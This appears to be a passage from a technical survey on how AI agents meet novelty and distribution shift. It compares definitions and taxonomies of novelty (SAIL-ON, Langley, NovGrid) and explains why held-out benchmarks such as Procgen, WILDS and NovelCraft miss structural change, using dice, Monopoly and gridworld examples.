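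The same method fails for the third die because the record of old totals contains no throws above 12 to weight. The weighted average is 6.8, while the true average is 10.5. Rescaling the weights to add up to 1 only raises the estimate to 9.2. Fang and colleagues prove the general result for classifiers. The weighted error on old data equals the true error on new data if the old support covers the new one, but is always too low if the new support extends beyond the old.

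An agent may still do well by chance in conditions its training didn't cover. In a small demonstration, Fang and colleagues trained classifiers to separate red and blue points on a grid of four squares, with nearly all the training data in the two left-hand squares. Importance weighting did well on the right-hand squares with one arrangement of the colours but failed completely with another. Their method did well with both because it also trained directly on the few labelled points from the right-hand squares. An agent that meets a sudden change has no labelled points from the new conditions until it collects them.

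New possibilities also complicate the definition of concept drift. One common measure of drift averages the gap between the old and new labels, |f_old(x) − f_new(x)|, over the inputs x that now occur. But if the forest system has only summer data, no old label exists for a reading of −10 °C. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, show that the measure can then take arbitrary values. They instead pair old inputs with new ones, mostly nearby ones, and compare the labels within each pair. This works even when the supports differ, but it requires a distance between inputs. That distance may be measured between raw inputs or in a model's learned representation, and inputs that are close in one may be far apart in the other.

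Using support as the dividing line has two drawbacks. First, if a sensor's errors can be any size, even if large ones are improbable, every reading is possible both before and after any change, so the support never changes. Second, Fang and colleagues warn that existing statistical tests can detect a shift in a distribution but are not good at detecting whether its support has changed.

Under a looser version of the same idea, a change is novel if an accurate description of the new world needs terms that the old description lacked. A lime-green Boardwalk meets this test, even if it looks like an ordinary blur through a noisy camera. This version handles noise better, but someone has to decide which terms belonged to the old vocabulary.

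### Drawing the line at the rules

Molineaux and colleagues divide an environment into its dynamics and its scenario generator. The dynamics include the types of object, the available actions, and the events and processes that change things. The scenario generator draws starting situations and, in their scheme, also contains the calculation that scores the agent. An R-transformation changes the dynamics, and a T-transformation changes the scenario generator.

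In one of their examples, rovers cross a grid of 36 squares, each with a 30% chance of being muddy. Raising the chance to 60% would be a T-transformation, since mud becomes more common but behaves as before. Letting mud spread from square to square during a run would be an R-transformation because it adds a process.

The distinction between T-transformations and R-transformations corresponds poorly to the one between distributional shift and structural novelty, and Molineaux and colleagues do not equate the two distinctions. One of their R-transformations changes the probability of an event. Players throw the dice during the game, so loading a die would change the dynamics, although it affects only how often each number comes up. Adding a third die would normally change the dynamics too. Separating rules from starting situations therefore puts both changes in the same category.

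T-transformations include some large changes. In a version of CartPole with moving blocks, Molineaux and colleagues double the blocks' starting speeds from 1 to 2 in either direction, so none of the old speeds occurs any more. They classify this as a novelty in objects. They also count a change in how performance is calculated as a T-transformation, such as a score that rewards an agent for lasting as long as possible without winning or losing. An agent that still plays to win will do badly under that score, even though nothing in the world has become more or less frequent.

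Researchers disagree about whether a changed score counts as novelty in the environment. In *Characterizing Robustness of Strategies to Novelty in Zero-Sum Open Worlds*, Kejriwal, Thomas and Li (2026) treat changed payoffs and changed rules alike. They altered the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma in 20 ways and the rules of poker in five, for example by letting a straight beat a flush.

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets nothing. A player then scores more by defecting, whatever the other does. Swapping the 3 and the 5 leaves the players and their available moves the same, but cooperating now scores more against a cooperator, so defecting is no longer always best.

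### Drawing the line at failed assumptions

In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, by contrast, the instructions and grading stay fixed, and novelty is a change to the software environment that breaks an assumption behind a previously successful strategy. For example, an agent may save its results in the /workspace directory, assuming it can write there. The experimenters make the directory read-only without telling the agent. The agent can still succeed if it restores write access.

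Read-only directories are common, so the change involves no new kind of thing, and the operating system follows its usual rules. If the permission is part of the starting situation, Molineaux and colleagues would presumably call the change a T-transformation. The change might barely affect how often directories are read-only overall, and it is a novelty only because the strategy depended on that one directory.

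This line is the closest to what matters for the agent, but it doesn't separate structural novelty from distributional shift. An agent that assumes fair dice is wrong once a die is loaded. Kejriwal and Thomas call a biased die a class novelty, though they are unsure whether it belongs to a previously unseen class and consider the distinction unimportant in practice. Boult and colleagues also allow a change in frequencies to count as world novelty, and Clary's causal definition covers both dice.

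The three lines give different answers for several of these examples:

| Change | New support or vocabulary? | Dynamics or scenario generator? | Assumption that may fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| One die becomes loaded | No | Dynamics | The dice are fair |
| Players throw a third die | Yes | Dynamics, if the rules set the number of dice | There are two dice |
| Gravity changes in CartPole | No new kind of thing | Dynamics | Gravity has its usual value |
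| Blocks start twice as fast | New speeds, but no new kind of thing | Scenario generator | Blocks start at the old speed |
| The score rewards a different result | No | Scenario generator | Winning earns the best score |
| A directory becomes read-only | No | Scenario generator, if permissions belong to the starting situation | The agent can write there |

A change in gravity is hard to classify even by the support criterion alone. The cart and pole can still be in the same positions as before, so the support of the states stays much the same. But the support of the transitions changes. Without random noise, each state and push lead to exactly one next state, and after even a tiny change in gravity, that next state is usually one that could not have followed before. A false assumption about gravity also need not do any harm, as Boult and colleagues found with their agent.

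Langley uses "structural" differently from Kejriwal and Thomas. He applies it to changes in the things in an environment, including shifts in the distribution of an attribute's values, such as kelp that is longer on average. He puts altered natural laws in a separate category. Longer kelp is therefore structural in his sense but looks like a distributional shift in theirs, while altered gravity looks structural in their sense but not in his.

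### Is every structural change a distributional shift?

A sceptic could say that all these changes are distributional shifts over a large enough space. For example, a camera with a fixed number of pixels can produce only a finite number of images, which already include any photograph it could take of an unknown insect. The insect's arrival makes some of these images more common but doesn't add to the set of possible images.

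The same argument works for agents. An agent with a fixed policy has one probability distribution over all possible sequences of observations, actions and rewards in the old environment, and another over the same sequences in the new one. The third die, altered gravity and the read-only directory then differ only in which sequences become more or less likely.

Mathematically, the objection is correct for any change that an agent could notice, because no agent could tell apart two environments that gave the same distribution over sequences under every policy. Dannenhauer and colleagues' test of noticeability already compares environments this way. The question is whether describing a change this way helps the agent.

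One reply is that probabilities do not by themselves show what is new, because the answer depends on how the agent represents its inputs. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, study systems that flag an input as anomalous when its probability density is low. They suppose that the system knows the density perfectly, and show that the method can still fail. When a function f recodes the inputs without losing information, the density changes as follows:

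density of f(x) = density of x / |f′(x)|

where f′(x) is the rate at which the recoding stretches the scale at x. Suppose that a reading x between 0 and 1 has density 2x. The density is then 0.2 at x = 0.1 and 1.8 at x = 0.9, so the reading of 0.1 looks far more unusual. If the system records z = x² instead, nothing is lost, since anyone can recover x by taking the square root. But the density of z is 1 everywhere, so no reading looks more unusual than any other. Le Lan and Dinh also show how to construct a recoding that gives the points whatever densities one likes.

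Le Lan and Dinh were trying to explain why other researchers' models, trained to estimate densities on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, did not flag pictures of house numbers as outliers. Le Lan and Dinh's argument implies that better density estimates would not necessarily have solved the problem, although poor estimates were one suspected cause.

This result does not fully answer the sceptic, because it concerns the density of single inputs under one distribution, and a shift is a difference between two distributions. When an agent compares the old and new densities of the same input, the stretching factor appears in both and cancels. Any recoding that loses no information therefore leaves the Kullback–Leibler divergence unchanged.

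Agents do lose information, however, which affects the size of the shift they can see. Suppose one of two dice is loaded as before. An agent that records the two dice separately gets 0.42 bits of evidence per throw. An agent that records only the total gets 0.14 bits, because some totals, such as 7 and 8, are about as likely as with fair dice. The second agent therefore needs about 47 typical throws instead of 16 to reach odds of 100 to 1.

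Improbable inputs also need not be new in an interesting way. Any particular sequence of 20 throws of two dice has a probability of less than 1 in 10³¹, so practically every sequence thrown is the first of its kind, but none is a novelty in Monopoly. *Representation Learning in Anomaly Detection* (2023) points out that rare samples may be of no interest. It recommends measuring how unusual an image is within a representation learned by a large pretrained model, where differences in meaning matter more than differences between pixels. This improves the results because unusualness is no longer measured in the space of all possible images.

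The other reply is that the agent has too few observations. There are more than 10⁷⁰⁰⁰ possible colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, the size used in CIFAR-10. Nobody can estimate a distribution over so many images by counting how often each occurs, and three photographs of an unknown insect would barely help. To learn from three photographs, the agent has to treat them as pictures of one kind of thing.

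The third die shows the same problem on a small scale. If an agent that keeps a tally of totals sees a 14, it can add an entry for 14, but the tally still gives no probability to 13 or 15, and it still predicts a 2 once in every 36 throws. With two dice, the probability of throwing no 2s in 107 throws is just under 5%, so the agent needs about that many throws to be fairly confident that 2s have stopped. An agent that can form the idea "there are now three dice" gets the whole new distribution after one look at the dice, including the fact that no single throw can move a player the two spaces from Park Place to Boardwalk.

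How much this matters depends on how many observations are available. Kejriwal and Thomas report that games with extra dice end after 200 to 500 circuits of the board per player, which takes far more than 107 throws. An agent that kept counting throws would therefore catch up within a single game, so their remark about few observations applies less to dice throws than to completed games. It applies much better to Langley's underwater vehicle, which cannot risk fouling its propellers a hundred times to learn about kelp.

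The replies show that a distribution over a vast space does little to help an agent with few observations, unless the agent's model already groups the possibilities in a useful way. They do not show that the world contains two separate kinds of change. If an agent's model includes the number of dice as an adjustable quantity, the third die only changes the value of that quantity, just as altered gravity only changes the value of gravity in a model of CartPole.

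This suggests a practical way to classify a change, based on what the agent must do to recover. If the agent can recover by re-estimating quantities already in its model, the change is effectively a distributional shift for that agent. If it has to add, remove or replace part of the model, the change is structural. The loaded die is therefore a shift for almost any Monopoly agent. The third die is structural for an agent with a fixed list of totals, but not for one whose model allows the number of dice to vary. This test is harder to apply to a neural network trained by trial and error, because the quantities in its model are hard to list.

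## What kinds of structural novelty are there?

To repair its model, an agent has to find the part that no longer fits, so it helps to sort structural novelties by the part of the world that changes. Kejriwal and Thomas use three categories in their Monopoly experiments:

- Class novelty introduces a kind of object or other entity that the agent has not seen before.
- Attribute novelty changes a property of a known kind of thing.
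- Representation novelty changes how entities and their features are specified, much like a switch to a different coordinate system.

The SAIL-ON programme later settled on a list of eight types, and other researchers have divided the same ground differently.

### A new building, a new colour and a new board

In Monopoly, a third kind of building besides houses and hotels would be a class novelty. An agent would not know its price, its effect on the rent or what a property must already have on it before a player can add one. If the agent's list of possible actions covers only houses and hotels, it cannot build the new kind to find out, but it still has to pay rent when it lands on a property where an opponent has built one.

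An extra die is a less clear case because dice are already part of the game. Kejriwal and Thomas discuss it alongside class novelty, but under the SAIL-ON guidance that Molineaux and colleagues reproduce, another object of an existing type is an "instance" novelty, separate from a new kind of object.

In Monopoly, turning Boardwalk lime green is an attribute novelty. On the standard US board, Boardwalk costs $400, Park Place costs $350, and a house on either costs $200. A player who wants three houses on Boardwalk must own both properties and, because players must build evenly, put at least two houses on Park Place. The total is $1,750, which is more than the $1,500 each player starts with. If only Boardwalk changes colour, the player needs neither Park Place nor its houses, and the total falls to $1,000.

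| | Standard board | Only Boardwalk turns lime green | Both turn lime green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour groups on the board | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| Properties a player must own to build on Boardwalk | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Rent on an empty Boardwalk if its owner does not have Park Place | $50 | $100 | $50 |
| Lowest cost of Boardwalk with three houses | $1,750 | $1,000 | $1,750 |

Three houses raise Boardwalk's rent to $1,400, almost all of a player's starting money. On the standard board, nobody can afford them from the starting money alone. If Boardwalk is the only lime green property, a player who lands there early can buy it, build three houses and still have up to $500 left. Opponents can also no longer keep Park Place to stop the owner from building. An agent that keeps its old strategy will leave Boardwalk without houses while it tries to buy Park Place, which it doesn't need.

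When both properties turn lime green, all the figures in the table return to their standard values.

Recolouring can also make building harder. In a 2020 conference demonstration, Kejriwal and Thomas let visitors give every property the same colour except those in one group. If only Boardwalk and Park Place stay blue, a player must own all 20 of the other properties to build on any of them. Realistically, a player can win only by collecting railroads or getting both blue properties. In most runs, two players each bought one blue property and refused to give it up. Everyone kept collecting $200 for passing Go, and the game tended never to end.

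Kejriwal and Thomas consider representation novelty more relevant to games that an agent sees as images. In the slingshot video game *Angry Birds*, for example, the picture could be turned upside down. Their Monopoly agents receive symbols instead, so Kejriwal and Thomas suggest scrambling the order of the board's spaces or stretching some of them. On one of their boards, each of the two tax spaces fills five consecutive positions.

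A player rolling two dice lands on about one space in seven, so the average number of tax payments per circuit rises from about 0.3 to 1.4. At $200 a payment, the figure Kejriwal and Thomas give, the average bill is about $286 per circuit, more than the $200 players collect for passing Go. Players therefore need to keep more cash. If Boardwalk were the stretched space, its owner would collect rent about five times as often, and other players would have good reason to pay well above the usual price for it.

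Stretching the tax spaces on this board changes how much players pay, so it seems at least as much an attribute novelty as a representation novelty. A purely representational change would encode the same game differently. For example, if the software numbered the 40 spaces backwards in its messages to the agent, the best strategy would stay the same, and the agent would only need to translate the numbers.

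### The SAIL-ON hierarchy

DARPA included a prototype "novelty hierarchy" in its 2019 call for proposals, with a warning that levels might be missing, redundant or in the wrong order. Langley lists nine kinds from an early presentation of the programme: object classes, object attributes, representations, relations, interactions, capabilities, environment, goals and context. After several revisions, the programme ended with eight types in three groups. Holder and colleagues illustrate each with a change to chess:

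| Group | Type | What is new or different | Chess example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single entities | Objects | Things without goals of their own | The board has more columns |
| Single entities | Agents | Things that pursue goals | The opponent uses a new opening strategy |
| Single entities | Actions | The behaviour of other agents | The opponent takes more time per move |
| Multiple entities | Relations | Fixed relationships between things | Rooks and bishops swap starting positions |
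| Multiple entities | Interactions | Behaviour that affects several things | Capturing an opponent's piece also removes one of the agent's |
| Complex phenomena | Environment | Conditions that do not belong to any particular thing | All pieces move forward one square every three turns |
| Complex phenomena | Goals | The objectives of other agents | A player must capture one of each type of piece to win |
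| Complex phenomena | Events | Series of changes that no agent directly causes at each step | Captured pieces re-enter the game after a delay |

In this version, the definition of every type covers "new classes, attributes, or representations" of something, whereas these were previously separate levels. This gives 24 possible combinations, some of which are illustrated by the changes to *Angry Birds* in *NovPhy*. A fan that blows objects to the right is a new class of agent, because the designers treat it as having a goal. An existing updraught that becomes stronger is a changed attribute of an action, and a storm that starts once the first bird is dead is a new class of event. An opponent's chess moves arriving in an unfamiliar notation would be a new representation of an action.

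Not every entry in the table is structural novelty in the sense of the previous section. An opponent who adopts a new opening still makes legal moves, and the main effect may be to make some familiar kinds of position more common. The entry for goals has a different problem, because a new way to win presumably applies to the tested agent as well as its opponent. Chadwick, Chao and colleagues (2023) argue in *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* that the tested agent's goal should stay fixed, since changing it would defeat the purpose of the experiment.

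### Langley's four groups

Langley starts from a description of the environment and asks how each part of it could change. His description has four parts:

- Space and time: the extent of the world, and conditions that vary from place to place, such as salinity or light. An ocean current might reverse, or a flat world might become a sphere.
- Structures: the things in the world, their categories and attributes, and also what agents believe. A new species might appear, or a known one might gain a new attribute.
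- Processes: how things change, including physical processes, the effects of agents' actions, and perception. Hailstorms might begin, a vehicle might turn more slowly than before, or its sensors might develop a blind spot.
- Constraints: what can happen and under what conditions, along with agents' goals and social norms. A chemical reaction might start at a lower temperature, or the rules of a race might change.

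Langley matches each of the nine early SAIL-ON kinds to a part of this framework. Object classes and attributes correspond to physical structures, interactions to physical processes, and relations to physical constraints. Capabilities correspond to control processes, which describe how actions affect the world, including the agent's own actions. The later hierarchy leaves these out, because its "actions" type covers only the behaviour of other agents. If an underwater vehicle's own rudder becomes less effective, Langley would clearly class this as a change in process, but it has no obvious place among the hierarchy's eight types.

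### Objects, actions and the length of the solution

Balloch, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *NovGrid*, use a world of square tiles in which an agent collects keys, opens doors and tries to reach a goal. They classify each novelty in three ways. It affects either objects or actions, meaning what the agent can do and with what effect. It concerns either one thing's own properties or a relationship between several things. It also changes the best solution in one of three ways:

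- A barrier makes the best solution longer, as when an unlocked door becomes locked.
- A shortcut makes it shorter, as when a locked door becomes unlocked.
- A delta leaves its length the same, as when a door needs a different key.

These choices give twelve combinations. Balloch and colleagues cover them all with eleven example novelties, because they count locking and unlocking a door as one novelty run in opposite directions. They leave out changes to the agent's task and to other agents' behaviour, so their scheme covers less than the SAIL-ON hierarchy. But unlike the other schemes, it includes whether the change helps or hinders. An agent that never explores may keep fetching a key for a door that is now unlocked, and it won't notice from its results because it still reaches the goal. Langley's problem statement excludes such a change because it doesn't worsen performance.

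### A door that now needs two keys

One of the eleven examples is a door that used to open with one key and now needs two. An agent that has learned to fetch one key and go straight to the door will get stuck there. The change fits into the four schemes as follows:

| Scheme | Category | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Class, attribute or representation | Attribute | Doors and keys already existed, but a property of the door has changed |
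| SAIL-ON hierarchy | Objects or relations | The number of keys can belong to the door alone or to the relationship between door and keys |
| Space and time, structures, processes or constraints | Constraints, or possibly structures | The condition for opening the door has changed, but it could also be recorded as an attribute of the door |
| Object or action | Object | The door is different, although opening it is an action |

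Under Molineaux and colleagues' formal tests for the eight SAIL-ON types, a novelty's category can depend on how the world is described. Suppose a door that opened with one key now needs two. If the description gives each door a number of keys needed, the change affects a property of a single object, so it counts as object novelty (a T-transformation). If the description instead records which keys fit which doors, the change adds a second fitting key to the conditions for opening. That involves a fixed relationship between two objects, so it counts as relation novelty (an R-transformation). Neither version counts as action novelty under these tests, because the agent itself opens the door.

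Balloch and colleagues' scheme has a similar ambiguity. They classify the door as an object novelty that involves a relationship and creates a barrier. But they also define action novelty to include changes in the conditions under which an action works, and holding two keys is a condition for opening the door.

The schemes do agree that no new kind of thing has appeared, that the agent's goal is the same, and that the agent moves and picks up keys as before. The agent therefore needs to revise what it knows about opening the door, but most of what it has learned about the grid still applies. Knowing this is probably more useful to the agent than knowing the exact name of the category.

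### Why the types are not a scale of difficulty

Langley uses the programme's tentative ranking of novelties to hypothesize that agents will recover more easily from changes to categories and attributes than from changes to interactions and capabilities. In terms of his four groups, changed structures should be easier to handle than changed processes. This is plausible for an underwater vehicle, which can learn to avoid an unfamiliar kind of kelp without relearning how to steer, whereas a change in how its rudder works affects every turn.

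He adds that researchers need to specify a task and choose the changes carefully before they can test this. An attribute may be irrelevant to the task, or changing it may indirectly alter a process. For example, if the objects a robot collects become denser, only an attribute has changed, but lifting them may no longer work as before.

Langley also hypothesizes that global changes will do more harm than local ones, but that agents will recover from them faster because global changes provide more evidence. The two hypotheses can lead to opposite predictions. The vehicle gets evidence of the faulty rudder every time it turns, but it may encounter the new kelp only once a week. It could therefore recover from the rudder fault faster, even though that fault is a change to a process.

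How much a novelty harms an agent doesn't follow the ranking either. Boardwalk's new colour changes only one attribute of one property, but it overturns the best strategy for the most expensive part of the board. In Boult and colleagues' CartPole experiment, by contrast, reasonable changes to gravity did not make the agent worse at balancing the pole.

Chadwick and colleagues accept that the SAIL-ON levels increase in complexity in one sense, but deny that novelties at higher levels are necessarily harder to detect, characterise or adapt to. In *Understanding and Estimating Domain Complexity Across Domains*, Doctor, Kejriwal and colleagues (2023) explain that complexity describes the space of possibilities, while difficulty is the challenge that a specific novelty poses within it. They report that SAIL-ON teams added easy, medium and hard grades within the levels, which would have been unnecessary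 if the level determined the difficulty.

Chadwick and colleagues show how such grades might work in a simulated mission. A fighter jet has to destroy an ammunition store without being shot down by nearby missile launchers, and the novelty is that the missiles fly further than before. They propose drawing the new range from a normal distribution with a mean of 50 km for the easy grade, 55 km for medium and 60 km for hard. The type of novelty stays the same, but a route that is safe at one range may be fatal at another. The grades also overlap. With the suggested standard deviations of 2 km for easy and 2.5 km for medium, an "easy" missile would outrange a "medium" one about 6% of the time.

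The order of the levels also varies between papers. Relations come before interactions in Holder and colleagues' table and after them in *NovPhy*. Molineaux and colleagues say that the word "hierarchy" is kept only for historical reasons, although they accept that novelties at higher levels may require more sophisticated models of the world. DARPA wanted measures that matched how difficult novelties are for AI systems, but the programme ended without a clear way to measure difficulty in advance.

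How difficult a novelty is depends on the agent. For its relations novelty, *NovPhy* moves the slingshot from the left side of the scene to the right. People adapted almost at once, while every AI agent scored zero. The agents that had adapted best to several other novelties still aimed with a planner built for the normal layout.

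## Why do benchmarks built on held-out samples miss structural novelty?

Most machine-learning benchmarks test a model on held-out samples, which its developers kept out of training but which came from the same process as the training data. These samples don't show how the model will perform if that process changes. For example, extra test levels with the slingshot on the left would have measured the ordinary skill of the *NovPhy* agents more precisely, but would not have revealed that they would fail with it on the right.

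### What a held-out score guarantees

A held-out score does come with a guarantee. Suppose that a model gets a fraction s of n test examples right, and that its accuracy over everything the same process could produce is a. If the examples are independent, and nobody used them to build or choose the model, then by Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory,

P( |s − a| ≥ ε ) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²)

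Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 gives the margin of error at 95% confidence, ε = √(ln 40 / 2n). With 10,000 examples, the margin is 0.0136, or about 1.4 percentage points. A model that scores 92% therefore has a true accuracy between 90.6% and 93.4%, barring an unlucky sample. The inequality holds for any model and any subject. A test with a hundred times as many examples has a margin a tenth as wide.

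A held-out test measures accuracy on the old process, before any structural change. Two Monopoly agents could play identically on the standard board even if one reads the colour groups from the board at the start of each game and the other has the eight standard groups fixed in its program. Given the same dice and opponents, they would win exactly the same games, so no number of standard games could distinguish them. If Boardwalk then turned lime green, a colour no other property has, only the first agent would detect that its owner could build there at once.

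The guarantee keeps some value if new conditions affect only a few cases. Suppose a model is 95% accurate on the old process, and a tenth of its future cases come from a process that was not sampled in the test. Its overall accuracy will be between 85.5% and 95.5%, depending on how it does on that tenth. This may be good enough for sorting photographs, but it is less reassuring for an underwater vehicle, because a single failure, such as the first time it encounters kelp, could destroy it.

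In a small demonstration in *Games of Knightian Uncertainty as AGI testbeds*, Samothrakis, Soemers and Machlanski (2024) fitted standard prediction methods to points on a curve but left a wide gap in the training data. On test points outside the gap, the mean squared error was about 0.01 for both a small neural network and LightGBM, a popular method based on decision trees. Inside the gap, it was 0.29 for the network and 0.42 for LightGBM. Samothrakis and colleagues think a person would easily fill in the pattern. The gap had training points on either side, so an input can lie between familiar values and still be unlike anything in training.

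### Unseen levels of a familiar game

Some benchmarks deliberately make the test examples differ from the training examples. How much they reveal about structural novelty depends on what they change.

Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, introduced Procgen, a set of 16 simple video games. A program generates the levels, varying the layout, the artwork, and where and when things appear. In the recommended test, an agent practises on 500 levels of a game and then plays levels from the game's full range. The rules, the 15 available actions and the image size of 64 by 64 pixels stay the same throughout.

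Testing on held-out levels catches agents that have memorised their training levels. Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels and found that small sets led to strong overfitting in almost every game. Agents needed as many as 10,000 training levels to do as well on unseen levels as on familiar ones. In another experiment, agents trained on levels in a fixed order. They became competent at the first several, which looked like progress, but when they were tested on levels in random order, they had learned almost nothing general.

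Procgen is still a held-out test, with whole levels as the samples. In Molineaux and colleagues' terms, neither the dynamics nor the scenario generator changes between training and testing. An agent that does well has probably learned how the game works, not just a route through it. But its score doesn't measure what it would do if a jump suddenly carried it twice as far.

### Unseen hospitals

Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, assembled ten datasets in which the training and test data come from different real-world sources, or from the same sources in different proportions. They call each source a domain and write the training data as a mixture:

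P_train = sum over domains d of q_d × P_d

Here P_d is the distribution of data from domain d, and q_d is its share. The test data are the same kind of mixture with different shares. A hospital absent from training is a domain whose share rises from zero.

One of the datasets, Camelyon17, consists of small images of lymph-node tissue, and the model has to decide whether the centre of each image contains tumour. According to *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), the training set has 302,436 images from 30 slides, ten from each of three hospitals. The main test set has 85,054 images from ten slides at another hospital, but the question and the two possible answers are the same. *Causally Guided Gaussian Perturbations for Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Medical Imaging* (2025), which still uses the dataset to test models under unfamiliar conditions, lists patients, tissue preparation, stains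 and scanners as the differences between hospitals.

The size of the test set is misleading because images from one slide share a patient and a stain, so they are not independent. If all 85,054 images were independent, Hoeffding's inequality would give a margin of error of about half a percentage point. Counting each slide as one sample reduces n to 10 and widens the margin to 43 points. For estimating how the model would do at the next unfamiliar hospital, the sample size is one, and the margin exceeds 100 points. Hoeffding's inequality allows for the worst case, and real hospitals surely vary less than that, but the reason to think so comes from general knowledge about hospitals rather than from the test.

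It isn't always clear which data count as unfamiliar, either. *Accuracy on the Line* uses "in-distribution" for images from the slides that supplied the training set. The 2025 study uses "in-domain" for images from a fourth hospital, on which it checks the model before testing it on a fifth. In the WILDS satellite data, the test images are from later years, but every region also appears in training. Even so, a standard model classified land use correctly in 55.3% of the images from the Americas and 32.8% of those from Africa.

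Koh and colleagues chose the shifts in WILDS to be difficult but solvable. They kept the training and test domains similar because no model can be expected to cope with arbitrary changes. They also left out datasets in which the shift caused no appreciable drop in performance, including one of driving scenes from different places. WILDS therefore shows that a change of data source can lower performance, but not how often it does.

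An ordinary held-out score can still be useful for comparing models across shifts like these. *Accuracy on the Line* reports a strong correlation between accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar data, so the better model at the old hospitals is often the better one elsewhere. But *When Successful Strategies Fail* found that structural changes can alter the ranking of language-model agents.

### Unseen classes and unseen combinations

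Tests of open-set recognition, the task of spotting images that belong to no known class, come closer to testing structural novelty. In a common version, researchers train a model on some of the ten classes in CIFAR-10 and test whether it flags photographs of the others. If the training set had no ships, ships are a new class for a model trained from scratch, but a pretrained model may well have been trained on thousands of ship images already.

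Everything else about the photographs stays the same, including their size and how they frame the object. The test also stops once the model flags the image, whereas an agent has to decide what to do about a ship heading towards it.

Other benchmarks combine familiar parts in unfamiliar ways. OGB-MolPCBA, another WILDS dataset, has about 438,000 molecules built on some 120,000 scaffolds, or core structures. The model predicts each molecule's results in a range of biological tests, and the molecules in the test set have scaffolds that were absent from training. Most of their atoms and bonds are familiar kinds, so a model can in principle use what it has learned about those parts.

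That works only while the parts behave as they did before. A structural change can violate this assumption without introducing an unfamiliar part, as when a door that used to open with one key now needs two.

| Benchmark | What is new in the test | What stays the same | A change outside its scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procgen | Layout, artwork, and where and when things appear | Rules, actions, image format and level generator | A jump carries the player twice as far |
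| Camelyon17 | The hospital, with its own patients, stains and scanners | The question and the two possible answers | Doctors need a third answer |
| CIFAR-10 with some classes held out | The kind of object | Image size, framing and the task of flagging | The object calls for a response |
| OGB-MolPCBA | The molecule's core structure | Chemistry and the list of biological tests | A biological test that is not on the list |

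### NovelCraft

In *NovelCraft*, Feeney, Schneider and colleagues (2022) objected to testing novelty detectors on repurposed datasets such as CIFAR-10. These are classification datasets, so each image shows one distinct object, fairly large and near the centre. Feeney and colleagues considered this a best case. An agent moving through a world may first see a new object at the edge of its view or half hidden behind something else.

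Feeney and colleagues built their alternative in Polycraft, a modified version of the video game *Minecraft*. An agent gathers wood and rubber to make a pogo stick, which takes a plan of about 60 actions. They recorded what the agent saw at each step, first in ordinary runs and then in runs with one change each. In 51 of the 53 kinds of change, they inserted an object that never appears in the ordinary task, such as a jukebox, and the object had no effect on play. The two changes that did affect play were fences around trees and a new species of tree that the agent could harvest more efficiently.

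The new things were often hard to see. They appeared in only about a quarter of the images from a typical changed run, and Feeney and colleagues discarded images in which they filled less than 1% of the picture. Five situations counted as normal, including runs with fences, anvils, sand or blocks of coal, so that detectors could learn from several normal classes. An image was novel if it contained something that belonged to none of the five.

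Feeney and colleagues then compared five detectors, each of which gives an image a novelty score:

- NDCC measures how far an image is from the nearest known class in a trained network's internal representation.
- ODIN slightly alters the image and checks how confidently a classifier labels the result.
- The deep ensemble averages the confidence of five classifiers.
- The autoencoder compresses an image, reconstructs it and measures the error.
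- The one-class support vector machine draws a boundary around the normal images.

The ranking depended on the measure. The area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve is the chance that a random novel image scores higher than a random normal one, so guessing gives 50%. The area under the precision–recall curve averages the share of alarms that are correct as the detector catches more of the novel images. Guessing gives 25% on this measure because novel images make up a quarter of the weighted test set. Both areas average over all alarm thresholds, but a deployed agent needs a single one, so Feeney and colleagues also reported results at two specific thresholds.

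| Detector | Area under ROC curve | Area under precision–recall curve | Normal images cleared when the detector catches 95% of novel ones | Novel images caught when 80% of alarms are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NDCC | 74.5% | 47.6% | 9.3% | 2.55% |
| ODIN | 70.5% | 38.3% | 0.0% | 0.11% |
| Autoencoder | 68.9% | 43.6% | 22.0% | 2.72% |
| One-class support vector machine | 58.4% | 29.8% | 9.7% | 0.00% |
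| Deep ensemble | 55.4% | 62.1% | 0.0% | 2.86% |

The deep ensemble has the worst ROC area but the best precision–recall area, 62.1%. That figure is hard to reconcile with the rest of its row, since the ensemble catches less than 3% of novel images when 80% of its alarms must be correct. It may have given many images the same score, which would leave few points on the curve. If the calculation joined distant points with straight lines, it would overstate the area. A single line from 100% precision at one end to 25% at the other would give 62.5%.

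The ranking changes even without that figure. The autoencoder is third by ROC area but does best when missing a novelty is a worse mistake than a false alarm. It is still not good enough to use, because in 1,000 images, 250 of them novel, it would catch about 238 of the novel ones but raise about 585 false alarms. With a threshold strict enough for 80% of alarms to be correct, no detector would catch more than about seven of the 250.

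How hard a novelty is to detect also depends on how it is represented. NovelCraft includes a symbolic record that lists every object in the world by name, so a jukebox is easy to detect from its unfamiliar name. When Feeney and colleagues tested symbolic detectors, they therefore hid unfamiliar names and used only changes that affected play. They also switched from scoring single images to scoring whole runs, which is easier. A detector that used both images and symbols reached an area under the ROC curve of 85.2%, compared with about 81.5% for either alone.

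NovelCraft avoids the problem of novel objects being large and centred in the image, but its detectors only process recordings. Most of the inserted objects are managed novelties in Boult and colleagues' sense, so an agent that ignored them would still complete its task of making a pogo stick.

### New to the system or new to its developer

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, raises an objection that applies to all these designs. He distinguishes system-centric generalisation, in which a system handles situations it has not met, from developer-aware generalisation, in which its developer has not met them either. A held-out sample is new to the system, but the developer usually knows a great deal about the process that produced it.

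Suppose the developer of a Monopoly agent reads about the lime-green Boardwalk and adds a rule for properties that form their own colour group. The agent will handle the change perfectly the first time it encounters it. The success is real and may be useful, but the developer did the adapting. ARC Prize, the organisation behind a series of puzzle tests that grew out of Chollet's paper, similarly argues that with enough task-specific knowledge built in, a score measures the developer's cleverness.

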